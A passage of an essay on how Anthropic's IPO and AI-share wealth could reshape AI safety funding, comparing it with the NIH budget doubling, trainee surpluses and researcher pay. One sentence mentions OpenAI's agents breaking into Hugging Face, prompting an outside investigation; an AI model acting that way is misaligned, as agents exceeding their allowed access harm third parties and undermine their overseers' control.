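Anthropic began selling its shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the offer price was $83 a share, and the seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares.

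The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, already holds about 26% of OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values this stake at about $130 billion. That figure implies a $500 billion valuation for OpenAI and is probably out of date. At a later valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth about $220 billion.

| Source | Value on paper | How firm the money is | What it is for |
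|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112bn at the offer price | A public promise with no legal force | Each founder decides |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75bn at a company value of $1.5tn | Subject to stockholder approval when announced; Anthropic owns the fund | Undecided; the main example is helping workers whom AI displaces |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | No separate figure | The company adds one or three shares for each one pledged | Staff decide |
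| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130bn to $220bn | The foundation already owns it but need not sell | Mostly health and protection against AI's risks |

TechCrunch estimated that the Anthropic fund, staff pledges and company matches could provide a total of $156 billion. That figure cannot include all of the founders' pledge, because the pledge and the fund alone come to about $187 billion.

The founders could legally change their minds. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, but that he expects these donors to follow through eventually. The company's match looks firmer than a personal pledge. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had recorded a non-cash charity expense in the accounts it showed to prospective investors, which a company would not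 normally do for a vague intention.

Much of the money also cannot arrive yet, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Safety groups that expand now in the hope of these employees' support would be relying on next year's share price as well as the donors' intentions.

### How much is meant for AI safety

Probably only a small part of this wealth will go to AI safety. Anthropic says it will keep safety and interpretability research inside the company because this work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is meant for other uses, such as large donations to traditional charities or payments to particular groups of people. It may not spend its Anthropic shares on lobbying or political giving.

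The founders and staff are also interested in a wide range of causes. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan discussed which charitable causes could do the most good when they were doctoral students. Transformer expects political campaigns and global health charities to get much of the staff's money. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one co-founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

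Some safety groups would turn down money from AI company shares. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives, because it has to judge their products. Groups that campaign against AI development are unlikely to get much from people who own shares in AI companies.

Even a small share could transform the field, though. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. If 5% of the added giving went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the funders on Manifund's list together expect to give in 2026.

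### What a change in the share price does

The value of the founders' pledge changes with the share price. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledge at $37.8 billion. By the listing in November, the pledge's value had almost tripled.

The value of the founders' pledge also moved sharply within two days of the listing. A pledge worth $112 billion at $83 a share covers about 1.35 billion shares. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, when ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) put the company's market value at $1.75 trillion. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) gives the next day's close as $88.91. The pledge was therefore worth about $131 billion after the first day and $120 billion after the second. That $11 billion fall was six times what Manifund's funders expect to give to AI safety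 in all of 2026.

No charity lost a grant because of it, and the pledge was still worth more than at the offer price. A single day's trading is weak evidence of what the founders will eventually give. But planning a research field around the higher figure would be a mistake.

The Public Benefit Fund's value could swing even more. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a 50% rise to $2.25 trillion would let the board increase the fund's holding from 5% to 7%. The fund's value would then more than double, from $75 billion to $157.5 billion.

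### Why more donors may not steady the total

Having many donors protects a field less if their fortunes rise and fall together, as those of many AI safety donors may. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors, and *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine 2026) quotes a New York Times report that his stake would probably be worth billions at the listing. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whose money started the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round. A fall in AI shares would reduce the wealth of both men, Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation.

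A standard formula from finance shows how much this matters. Let w be each funder's share of the field's money, so that all the shares add up to 1. Suppose every funder's giving has the same volatility σ, meaning the typical size of its yearly swings, and that any two funders' giving has a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that they vary independently, and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the total, which is its volatility squared, is

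σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)Σw²]

Σw² is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if there is a single funder and approaches 0 if there are very many small ones. More donors can shrink only the second term in the bracket, because the first term, ρ, doesn't depend on the number of donors.

Manifund's figures give a Σw² of 0.54 for 2025 and 0.33 for 2026, equivalent to about two equal funders in 2025 and about three in 2026. The table shows how volatile the total would be in each case, compared with a single funder.

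| Mix of funders | Σw² | Volatility if ρ = 0 | Volatility if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| AI safety in 2025 | 0.54 | 74% | 95% |
| AI safety in 2026 | 0.33 | 57% | 93% |
| Ten equal funders | 0.10 | 32% | 91% |
| Very many small funders | near 0 | near 0% | 89% |

The change between 2025 and 2026 would have made total funding much steadier if funders varied independently, but it makes almost no difference if the correlation between them is 0.8. At that correlation, even thousands of donors would make the total only about a tenth less volatile than funding from a single donor.

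The 0.8 correlation is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the real one. Good Ventures also owns things other than AI shares, and donors do not cut their giving in exact proportion to their wealth. More donors would still protect a group if one funder changed its mind, as Good Ventures did about the groups it dropped. Two donors who both own Anthropic shares can disagree about which research is worth paying for.

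Stan points out that, awkwardly, independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their share prices. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Redwood's money comes from Coefficient Giving.

### How likely a crash is, and what it would change

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, wrote the list *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) for an AI safety strategy meeting in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people who knew the subject. The first question is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Another said that AI systems now forecast better than people, so funders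 could ask them for the odds of an Anthropic crash.

A 10% risk is not high, but the two-year period it covers ends in October 2028, and several of the field's largest grants run out that year. A crash shortly before then would leave the groups that had grown fastest asking for renewals just as their funders became poorer.

An 80% fall would still leave a great deal of money. At a fifth of the offer price, the founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion, or twelve times what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. If Berger's $40 billion a year fell by the same proportion, 5% of what remained would be $400 million a year. Whether that would be a disaster or a large new source of support depends on whether the field had already come to rely on $2 billion a year from this source.

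One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might matter less because funding would also be less valuable. If AI shares collapse because progress has stalled, AI able to transform the world is probably further away. Another commenter thought a crash would make AI systems less likely to start rapidly improving themselves soon. Researchers would have less money each year but more years to work. NIH had no such offset after 2003, since diseases did not become less urgent when Congress ended the rapid budget increases.

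The argument works only if the shares fall because AI has slowed down. They could also fall because a cheaper competitor takes customers, or because investors decide that AI companies have borrowed too much. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's chatbot. In cases like these, AI could keep advancing while safety groups lost their funding.

AI safety lost one of its largest funders when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, just as the fastest growth in the history of AI was beginning. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. FTX's money came from cryptocurrency, so its failure had nothing to do with AI's prospects. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares are at least more likely to run short of money when AI is slowing down.

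A deliberate slowdown could also reduce safety funding. At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. If keeping that promise greatly reduced its profits, its shares would presumably fall, and the donations with them. Safety groups would then lose money because a company was doing what many of them want, which would be much easier to accept than losing it in a crash during a race.

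### What could keep the money steady

Foundations can save, which gives them a large advantage over a yearly legislature. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion and each year spends 5% of its average wealth over the last three years, or $500 million. If its wealth then drops by 80% and stays there, this rule cuts spending to $367 million in the first year, $233 million in the second and $100 million in the third. (This ignores investment returns and the effect of spending on the foundation's wealth.) The whole cut still comes, but grantees get two years to prepare for the worst of it, which NIH cannot give its own grantees.

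A foundation can also draw on its savings to avoid cutting grants. If a crash halved the $7.9 billion that Good Ventures held in mid-2024, the rest could fund $1 billion of AI grants a year for nearly four years, provided that Good Ventures spent it on nothing else. If timelines are short, four years may be most of the time that matters. But Good Ventures might not choose to do this. When its main donor's wealth fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy raised its standards for grants, as careful funders normally do.

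Government money could help more, because it depends much less on AI shares. If a government supplied a fixed tenth of the field's money, the total would become a tenth less volatile. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, replacing a single donor with thousands would reduce volatility by about as much. Supplying a tenth on top of what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026 would cost governments about $200 million a year.

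There seems to be no full count of what governments now spend on AI safety. The UK government started what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million, a large sum for this field. The first round of the institute's Alignment Project came to only about 2% of what Manifund's funders expect to give this year. OpenAI is also one of the project's backers, so its funding is not fully separate from AI company money.

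Governments also change their priorities. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis towards national security and American competitiveness. If an AI crash dragged down the rest of the economy, as one of Chen's commenters says some Anthropic employees expect, tax revenues would fall too. A government would still be a useful funder, because elections and share prices rarely reduce a field's funding at the same time.

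Donors could reduce the risk by selling AI shares early and keeping the proceeds in less volatile assets, but so far they have had good reasons not to. When Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers because many employees thought the company was worth more than $380 billion. Nine months later it listed at $1.5 trillion, so anyone who had sold in February to protect future grants would have had far less to give away.

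## Trainees and the jobs open to them

The NIH doubling also produced a surplus of trainees. Steadier funding alone would not prevent such a surplus, because laboratories can take on students and postdocs much faster than universities create permanent posts for them.

### How grants produced too many postdocs

Freeman and Van Reenen found that the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18% during the doubling, while senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13%. That gap looks modest, but it came on top of a surplus that had been building since the early 1980s. There were 54 postdocs for every 100 tenured life scientists in 1987 and 77 by 1999. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs got academic jobs, whereas in the 2000s only 20–30% could expect a position in academic research. (The earlier figure may also include teaching jobs, so the fall could be somewhat smaller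 than it looks.)

The doubling therefore made an old problem worse. A National Research Council committee had called for slower growth in life science doctorates in 1998, just as the money began to rise. Gomez Diaz reports in a 2012 master's thesis that some people attacked the committee's advice and others ignored it. Professors had also started retiring later because, after 1994, universities could no longer force them to retire at a fixed age.

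Laboratories found many of their extra postdocs abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had earned their doctorates outside the United States. American universities took longer to respond because a biomedical doctorate usually takes more than five years. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) reports that students who enrolled during the boom began to graduate just as NIH's budget stalled. From 2006 the number of new doctorates generally exceeded the growth in related jobs, so people stayed longer in postdocs and started their careers on lower relative pay.

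### The academic reproduction number

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue measured this imbalance in 2014 with an idea from epidemiology. The basic reproduction number of a disease, R₀, is the number of people whom one patient infects in a population with no immunity. The academic version is the number of PhD graduates whom one professor trains in a career. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, calculate it as

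R₀ = 20 × (PhD graduates per year ÷ tenured and tenure-track faculty)

where 20 is the length of an average career in years. If the number of professors stays the same, each of them needs only one successor, so a graduate's chance of a tenure-track post is roughly 1/R₀. For biomedicine, Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues (2014), in *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences*, estimate one such post for every 6.3 graduates, or a chance of about 16%.

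R₀ can be high without a funding surge. Roy and colleagues estimate that it averaged 8.1 in American engineering between 2006 and 2021, although engineering had no funding increase comparable to the NIH doubling. Universities seem to train far more researchers than they can employ whenever trainees are the main source of research labour. Using R₀ to measure the surplus also means counting everyone who does not become a professor, including many who never wanted to. Blume-Kohout and Clack cite a survey in which only 39% of life science students rated research professorships as extremely attractive early in their doctorates, and 33% near graduation.

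### Long training and the cobweb cycle

Long training can turn a temporary shortage into a surplus. When demand for scientists jumps, new ones take years to train, so pay rises. The high pay attracts students, who all reach the job market several years later. Pay then falls, and new students stay away until there is another shortage. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, after the shape it makes on a graph of supply and demand. Richard Freeman applied it to engineers in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), three decades before he studied the NIH doubling.

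The same pattern shows up among German law professors, who spend about eight years qualifying for a chair. *The Hog Cycle of Law Professors* analyses 42 years of data and finds that when more people qualified in one year, fewer tended to qualify eight years later. Two rapid expansions of German universities, in the 1970s and after reunification, started the cycles.

The cobweb model assumes that students judge a career by today's job market. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) disputes this, finding that American engineering data fit a model in which students look ahead reasonably well. In that model, high enrollment deters new students because they expect more competition. However, the National Academies, in describing the model, note that turning points are much harder to forecast than long trends.

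Biomedical students do not seem to have looked very far ahead. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that a 1% rise in biomedical scientists' relative pay was associated with about 3.4% more enrolment in the same year, as the cobweb model predicts. Their analysis covers only about twelve years, so it is weak evidence about how students form expectations. But the end of the budget doubling was easier to foresee than most turning points, because Congress had set out to complete it in five years.

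Enrolment followed NIH funding for students even more closely than it followed pay. Each extra place that NIH funded brought in about one extra student that year. A well-informed student might still take a funded place in a doctoral programme despite poor job prospects afterwards. If funded places are the main reason students enrol, better career advice would help only a little, and whoever funds the places largely decides how many trainees there will be.

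### How many people are training for AI safety

AI safety funders are now paying for many more training places. An April 2026 estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year. That is about twice the roughly 1,100 people who worked full-time in the field in September 2025, according to the most detailed count available. Around 600 of them did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects.

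The count is rough. It covers people at organisations known for AI safety and misses many academics who do similar work under another name. One critic thought it might be 50–100% too low, judging by how much the same person's earlier estimates had risen when revised. It also overcounts in places. It includes one group twice, and it lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre where, according to a researcher there, perhaps a quarter worked on the relevant risks.

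Growth is even harder to measure. The count gives 21% a year for technical researchers, but it assumes that every organisation has had its current staff since it opened, which overstates past numbers and understates growth. A 2022 count found about 400 people in total. Comparing the two totals would imply growth of 40% a year, but the later count included more organisations.

If the field doubled from 1,100 people in a year, it would add enough jobs for about half of that year's fellows, even if nobody else took any of them. If the true starting number was 2,200, doubling would add enough jobs for nearly all the fellows. Some people also complete more than one fellowship, so there are fewer fellows than there seem to be. Whether AI safety already has a surplus of trainees like biomedicine's therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

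MATS (2026) reported about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 fellowship. It offered places to about 120 of them, or 5%, and put another 63 on a waiting list. Pivotal, a similar programme, typically accepts about 3% of applicants.

Some of the rejected applicants would probably have done as well as those admitted. In three earlier MATS cohorts, applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did in the program.

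Those who do get in have mostly found work. MATS says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The spring 2024 group had a slower start. MATS reports that 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months and a third were doing independent research. Independent research often means living on a short personal grant, so for some it resembles a postdoc. MATS is one of the most competitive programmes, and graduates of less prestigious ones may do worse.

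### What shorter training changes

The most obvious difference from biomedicine is that AI safety training is shorter. A MATS fellowship lasts ten to twelve weeks, and MATS says that over 80% of fellows then receive an extension of six to twelve months. Most are therefore ready for a job within about fifteen months of starting. Many have already spent years studying computer science or a related subject, so AI safety funders pay for only the last part of their education.

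A simple version of the cobweb model shows why this matters. QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model*, a programming lesson based on Ryoo and Rosen's work, treats the length of training as a separate quantity, k. Suppose a field has 1,000 workers and funders suddenly raise the number of jobs from 1,000 to 2,000. Each year, the number of people who start training equals a quarter of the jobs that are still unfilled. They ignore everyone already in training, and nobody ever leaves the field. If J(t) is the number of jobs and N(t) the number of qualified workers in year t, then

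N(t+k) = N(t+k−1) + ¼[J(t) − N(t)]

with no new trainees once the jobs are full. The table shows how many workers the field ends up with if the jobs last, and if funders cut them to 1,500 after three years.

| Length of training | Final workers if 2,000 jobs last | Final workers if jobs fall to 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2,000 | 1,578 |
| Two years | 2,000 | 1,688 |
| Six years | 2,875 | 2,188 |

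When training takes six years, six groups of students enrol before the first one graduates, all seeing the same 1,000 vacancies. The field trains 875 people too many, even without a funding cut. When training takes one year, each new group can see how many jobs the last one filled, so the numbers settle at 2,000. If funders cut the jobs to 1,500 after three years, one-year training leaves a surplus of 78 people and six-year training leaves 688.

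Short training also makes it easier for trainees to predict the job market. A doctoral student in 2000 had to guess what NIH would be doing in 2006, while an AI safety fellow has to guess only a year or so ahead. Many of the organisations that might hire fellows already have grants covering that period.

Quick training gives much less protection to people who already have jobs. If funders waited until the field had nearly 2,000 workers and then cut the jobs to 1,500, almost 500 people would lose their posts however quickly they had trained. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when FTX collapsed. It could happen again if several large grants expire in 2028 without renewal.

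AI safety trainees can also create jobs, which biomedical postdocs rarely can because they can't set up new professorships. An AI safety fellow with a good plan can ask a funder to pay for a new organisation. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams. One of these organisations is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A surplus of trainees may therefore partly correct itself, as long as funders still have money for new groups.

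### Why a shortage of mentors still limits growth

AI safety can have too many juniors and too few senior people at the same time. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of promising beginners but few senior researchers able to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few people well, so even organisations with money to spend mainly hire people who need little help. This evidence comes from interviews rather than a measured survey, and MATS's income depends on training researchers. But the findings partly go against its interest, since they suggest that many more beginners would not be very useful.

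According to its alumni analysis, MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. It now runs three cohorts a year, so a mentor who took 1.2 fellows in every cohort would train about seven people in two years. That is slightly more than a typical biomedical professor trains in a career, by the R₀ estimate. The comparison overstates how much training the fellowships provide, because fellows get months of supervision, compared with years for doctoral students. Some of the hiring managers said that a three-month project was too short to show whether someone could do research independently or worked well only under close supervision.

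The long delay in the cobweb model therefore reappears in the supply of mentors. If a fellow needs four more years of experience before supervising others well, this year's fellows can't ease the mentor shortage until about 2030. That may be too late if AI timelines are short. The quickest alternative is to bring in people who already know how to lead research, as Coefficient Giving hopes to do through Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians.

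*There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), an essay by a founder of Apollo Research, argues that the field makes its own shortage worse. All senior people were once juniors, and some newcomers have managed teams in other industries and could supervise others early on. The founder guessed that there were two to twenty times as many capable candidates as places, depending on how much initial training an employer would accept, and thought many of them could contribute within half a year with decent mentoring. The founder had just started an organisation and admits to being biased, and made the guess when money was scarce. Now that money is more plentiful, the argument for letting less experienced people lead small teams is stronger, although each new group also needs a leader who might otherwise have mentored people in an existing group.

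AI may make the junior surplus larger. The managers in the MATS interviews expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI took over more of the coding and experiments. They found that senior engineers used AI tools better because they could spot bad code, while juniors often accepted it. A fellow who trained mainly to run experiments quickly could see demand for that skill fall within a year or two, even while funding was still rising. Biomedical trainees faced no comparable change during the doubling.

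### Whether industry takes the surplus

Biomedicine also had an industry that could hire its trainees, so the prospect of jobs at AI companies does not guarantee that AI safety trainees will find work. Gomez Diaz reports that the number of biomedical PhDs working in industry doubled between 1995 and 2008, while the number in academia stayed roughly flat. Drug and biotechnology companies also spent more on research than NIH did. Between 1999 and 2010 they averaged $36 billion or $51 billion a year, depending on which of Blume-Kohout and Clack's two sources one uses, while NIH averaged $29 billion.

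New life scientists also had relatively low unemployment. But many first spent years in temporary posts, and some ended up in jobs that did not require a doctorate. Jobs in industry reduced the harm from the surplus but did not prevent it.

AI safety trainees can move into industry jobs faster than biomedical postdocs could, and for far more pay. Anthropic says that over 40% of the first cohort in its fellowship programme joined the company full time. Researchers can make such a move within months of starting to train, so they have little reason to spend years in temporary posts. The strongest technical trainees therefore face a much smaller risk of a stalled career than biomedical postdocs did in 2004.

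The bigger risk for the field is that these people's new jobs may work against its goals. A biologist who leaves a university for a drug company usually goes on fighting disease, but an AI safety researcher who joins a frontier lab may end up in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Many people in AI safety think this work makes the original problem worse, so training someone who then does it could do more harm than training nobody.

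So far there is little sign that many fellows go on to work on AI capabilities. In a 2024 survey by MATS, three alumni said they were working or interning on capabilities. Two were on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at Anthropic, and one of them described the work as "alignment and pretraining". The third was helping safety-related startups. The number could be too low, since alumni who had left safety work may have been less likely to answer and people can disagree about what counts as safety. But it would have to be far too low for capabilities work to be common among alumni.

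People rejected by fellowships and safety organisations may be more likely to go into capabilities work. The Apollo founder warned in an essay that some would join capabilities teams at technology companies because they could not find a safety job. There seem to be no figures on how many do. Most would presumably have worked in technology anyway, so rejection does not necessarily add anyone to capabilities work.

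### Whether the labs are the right place for safety researchers

Some kinds of safety research may not suffer when people leave for a frontier lab. A method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is useful only if it does not ruin the model's coding or accuracy. The hiring managers MATS spoke to said that fitting such methods into a real product could not be studied outside frontier labs. Lab researchers can also work on models that outsiders have not seen. If three or four companies make the most important safety decisions, the field is succeeding when it sends good people to them.

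The opposite case is that labs take the people the rest of the field can least spare. Apollo's founder complains in an essay that many capable mentors hold well-paid jobs at big labs, with plenty of computing power and talented colleagues, and have little reason to train newcomers. Outside groups also do work that a company cannot credibly do itself, such as testing whether its own models are dangerous. And a company can reassign a safety team when its priorities change, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team.

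The complaint about mentors looks weaker now than it did in 2023. MATS's next cohort has mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some lab researchers do train people outside their companies, though they probably do less of it than they would at a nonprofit.

Using charitable money to train a lab's future staff is harder to justify. When Anthropic pays for its own fellowship, the company bears the cost of finding and training its recruits. When a donor pays for a MATS fellow who then joins a frontier lab, the lab gets a trained researcher at the donor's expense. The donation may still be worthwhile if the fellow does safety work the lab would not otherwise have done. If the lab would have hired another good candidate anyway, the donor has mostly saved a rich company some recruitment costs.

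### When the labs might stop hiring

Jobs outside grant-funded research help trainees most if employers keep hiring when grants fall. In biomedicine they did at first, because drug companies depended on sales and investors, not on NIH's budget. Those companies were still adding scientists when that budget stalled in 2003. The 2008 recession then made a weak job market worse.

Outside grant-funded work, AI safety trainees have richer potential employers than science trainees did, but those employers' finances are more closely tied to the grants. If a donor loses interest, or loses a fortune made outside AI, the AI labs can go on hiring. This is roughly what happened after FTX failed, as OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. But if AI shares crash, donors with AI wealth will have less to give just as the labs need to save money, so trainees would lose openings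 at grant-funded organizations and at labs at the same time.

Labs might cut safety jobs less than other jobs, and a company that slowed down to make its systems safer might even want more safety researchers. But funders cannot count on this, and lab jobs are least reliable as a fallback in the kind of crash that would damage grants most.

### Who cannot use this outlet

Most rejected applicants cannot count on a frontier lab job either. Labs are at least as selective as the fellowships, and the managers told MATS that when they need people to turn safety research into products, they often use engineers they already employ. A good programmer whom MATS rejects can usually still earn a living at an ordinary technology company, but the field loses a potential researcher.

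Some applicants drop out after repeated rejections. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), by someone who has received several rejections, compares the messages from more than 20 programmes. Nearly all the programmes advise people to apply again, which is poor advice for someone who has applied to the wrong kind of programme. Some send only a few sentences and no suggestions, although an applicant who narrowly misses one fellowship might be a good candidate for another. Referring those applicants elsewhere would cost much less than training new ones, but the receiving programme would still need mentors for them.

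The labs clearly have far fewer jobs for policy people than for technical ones. The 2025 count listed about 20 governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of roughly 500 non-technical workers in the whole field. The count left out Anthropic's governance staff, so the true number is higher. Policy fellowships probably produce several hundred graduates a year, and some of the jobs they want require a particular citizenship or a move to Washington or Brussels. Managers in the MATS interviews said that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs did not know how government works, so posts can stay unfilled even when there are more fellows than jobs.

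Policy trainees may be the closest match to the biomedical postdocs of the 2000s, because the jobs they hope for are limited and mostly outside the AI industry. But they can also work in government and general policy organisations. Someone who takes an ordinary job in a legislature may still work on AI laws, and would gain the experience that safety groups say they cannot find.

Operations staff handle hiring, money and events. AI safety groups report hundreds of applicants for some of these jobs, but few with both professional experience and a good understanding of the field. An accountant or event manager can find work almost anywhere, so a fall in safety funding would not leave them out of work for long. Someone whose only experience is running AI safety fellowships would have more trouble, since few employers outside the field need that skill.

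## Whether money buys more research or higher pay

Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce, so funders with more to spend could end up paying the same people more. Economists raised this worry about government science just as the NIH doubling began.

### Goolsbee's argument

Most research spending goes to salaries, and training a scientist takes years. If a government suddenly spends more on research, employers compete for existing scientists and bid up their pay. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) concluded that a significant fraction of extra federal research money goes into higher wages.

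Austan Goolsbee, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared federal research spending with the pay that scientists and engineers reported in a national survey. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), and for most of that time at least half of federal research money went to defence. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, who did much of the defence work. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise, so a general boom in engineering probably doesn't explain the rise in pay.

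*Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer, 2001) gives the example of 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If total spending on physicists also grew by 11%, it could have paid for only about 4.5% more of them. This is rough, since many physicists worked for employers without federal money.

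Those employers also faced higher costs. In Goolsbee's example, defence research raises the pay of electrical engineers, so a computer manufacturer that employs them can afford less research of its own. Goolsbee thought the usual estimates of what research policy achieves might be 30–50% too high. If so, a programme that seems to produce 100 extra units of research would really produce between 67 and 77.

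Later evidence is more encouraging. A study by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, summarised by the Washington think tank ITIF (2019), found that a 10% increase in government spending on defence research led to 4.3% more private research spending. According to The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, the study used data on industries in several rich countries and on French firms, and found that companies did employ more researchers.

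Both findings can be true, because an industry can hire researchers from other industries or from abroad even when the country as a whole has few to spare. Hiring should be easier for AI safety than it was for American physics in the 1980s, because AI safety has much larger fields to hire from.

### How supply divides the money

A short calculation shows how much depends on supply. Suppose a field spends all its money, S, on N workers who each earn w. Then

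S = w × N

If pay rises by 1%, the number of people willing to work in the field rises by about ε%, where ε is the elasticity of supply. If ε is constant, N is proportional to w^ε, so S is proportional to w^(1+ε). Doubling S therefore multiplies pay by 2^(1/(1+ε)) and the number of workers by 2^(ε/(1+ε)).

The table gives the results for a doubling and for a sixfold rise, which is how much Coefficient Giving's AI commitments should grow between 2024 and 2026.

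| Elasticity | Spending doubles: workers | Spending doubles: pay | Spending rises sixfold: workers | Spending rises sixfold: pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +100% | 0% | +500% |
| 0.5 | +26% | +59% | +82% | +230% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | +145% | +145% |
| 3 | +68% | +19% | +283% | +57% |
| Unlimited | +100% | 0% | +500% | 0% |

Pay absorbs so much of the money because the raise that attracts newcomers also goes to everyone already in the field. In a field of 1,000 people who each earn $100,000, with a labor supply elasticity of 0.5, doubling the budget to $200 million would increase the workforce to 1,260 and pay to about $159,000. Of the extra $100 million, $59 million would go to the original 1,000 people and $41 million to the 260 newcomers.

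The calculation assumes that everyone earns the same. An employer who can pay newcomers more without raising anyone else's salary gets more people for the money. The calculation also assumes that newcomers are as good as existing researchers, and it ignores every cost except pay. Elasticity also depends on time, because more people can retrain in ten years than in one.

### Pay during the NIH doubling

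The NIH doubling doesn't seem to have raised pay nearly as much as a low elasticity would predict. Freeman and Van Reenen cite Goolsbee's argument but add that higher pay should attract more talent in the long run and that scientists now move easily between countries.

Their two figures for real NIH growth, 76% by consumer prices and 66% by research costs, imply that research costs rose only about 6% faster than consumer prices over five years. This suggests that supply responded fairly quickly. If NIH had been the only employer and the elasticity of supply had been 0.5, pay would have risen by 46%.

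NIH was far from the only employer, and the cost index includes supplies and equipment, so some scientists could have received larger raises than the index shows. But immigration probably explains much of the difference, since laboratories found many of their extra postdocs abroad. Romer describes an earlier case, in which the number of American science and engineering doctorates going to non-citizens doubled from about 4,500 a year in 1986 to 9,000 in 1995, while the number going to citizens rose only from about 8,000 to 10,000.

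Even within government science, the effect of funding on pay varies a lot. It was visible for defence engineers, many of whom had to be American citizens, and much weaker for biologists.

### Who sets the price of AI safety researchers

Federal agencies were large enough to raise physicists' pay, but AI safety donors are probably too small to do the same for machine-learning researchers. AI safety had roughly 600 technical researchers in 2025. Anthropic alone has more than 2,500 employees, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). In August, the company had over 500 open positions and was offering staff software engineers, a senior grade, base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 plus shares.

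Frontier labs set the salaries that nonprofits have to compete with when they want the same people, so nonprofits' costs can rise even when donations don't. This could make a halt in funding growth worse than it was for NIH. When a government stops increasing its research budget, it also stops bidding up scientists' pay. If AI safety donors stopped increasing their giving while the labs kept hiring, nonprofits would have to give raises out of a flat budget or lose people.

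The elasticity varies across the field. It is probably high for beginners, since fellowships turn away many capable applicants who would take a safety job at current salaries. It may be below 1 over a year or two for people who can lead research, because there are so few of them anywhere. Coefficient Giving reports having more promising projects than people to work on them. Recruiting established mathematicians should raise the elasticity somewhat.

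The labs have less effect on pay for policy and operations staff. A policy researcher is more likely to compare a nonprofit's offer with a salary in government or at a think tank, so the nonprofit can hire one without competing with Anthropic.

### Why matching lab pay can still add researchers

When grantees raise salaries to compete for top talent, as Coefficient Giving advises, the raises can look the same in their accounts as the inflation Goolsbee described.

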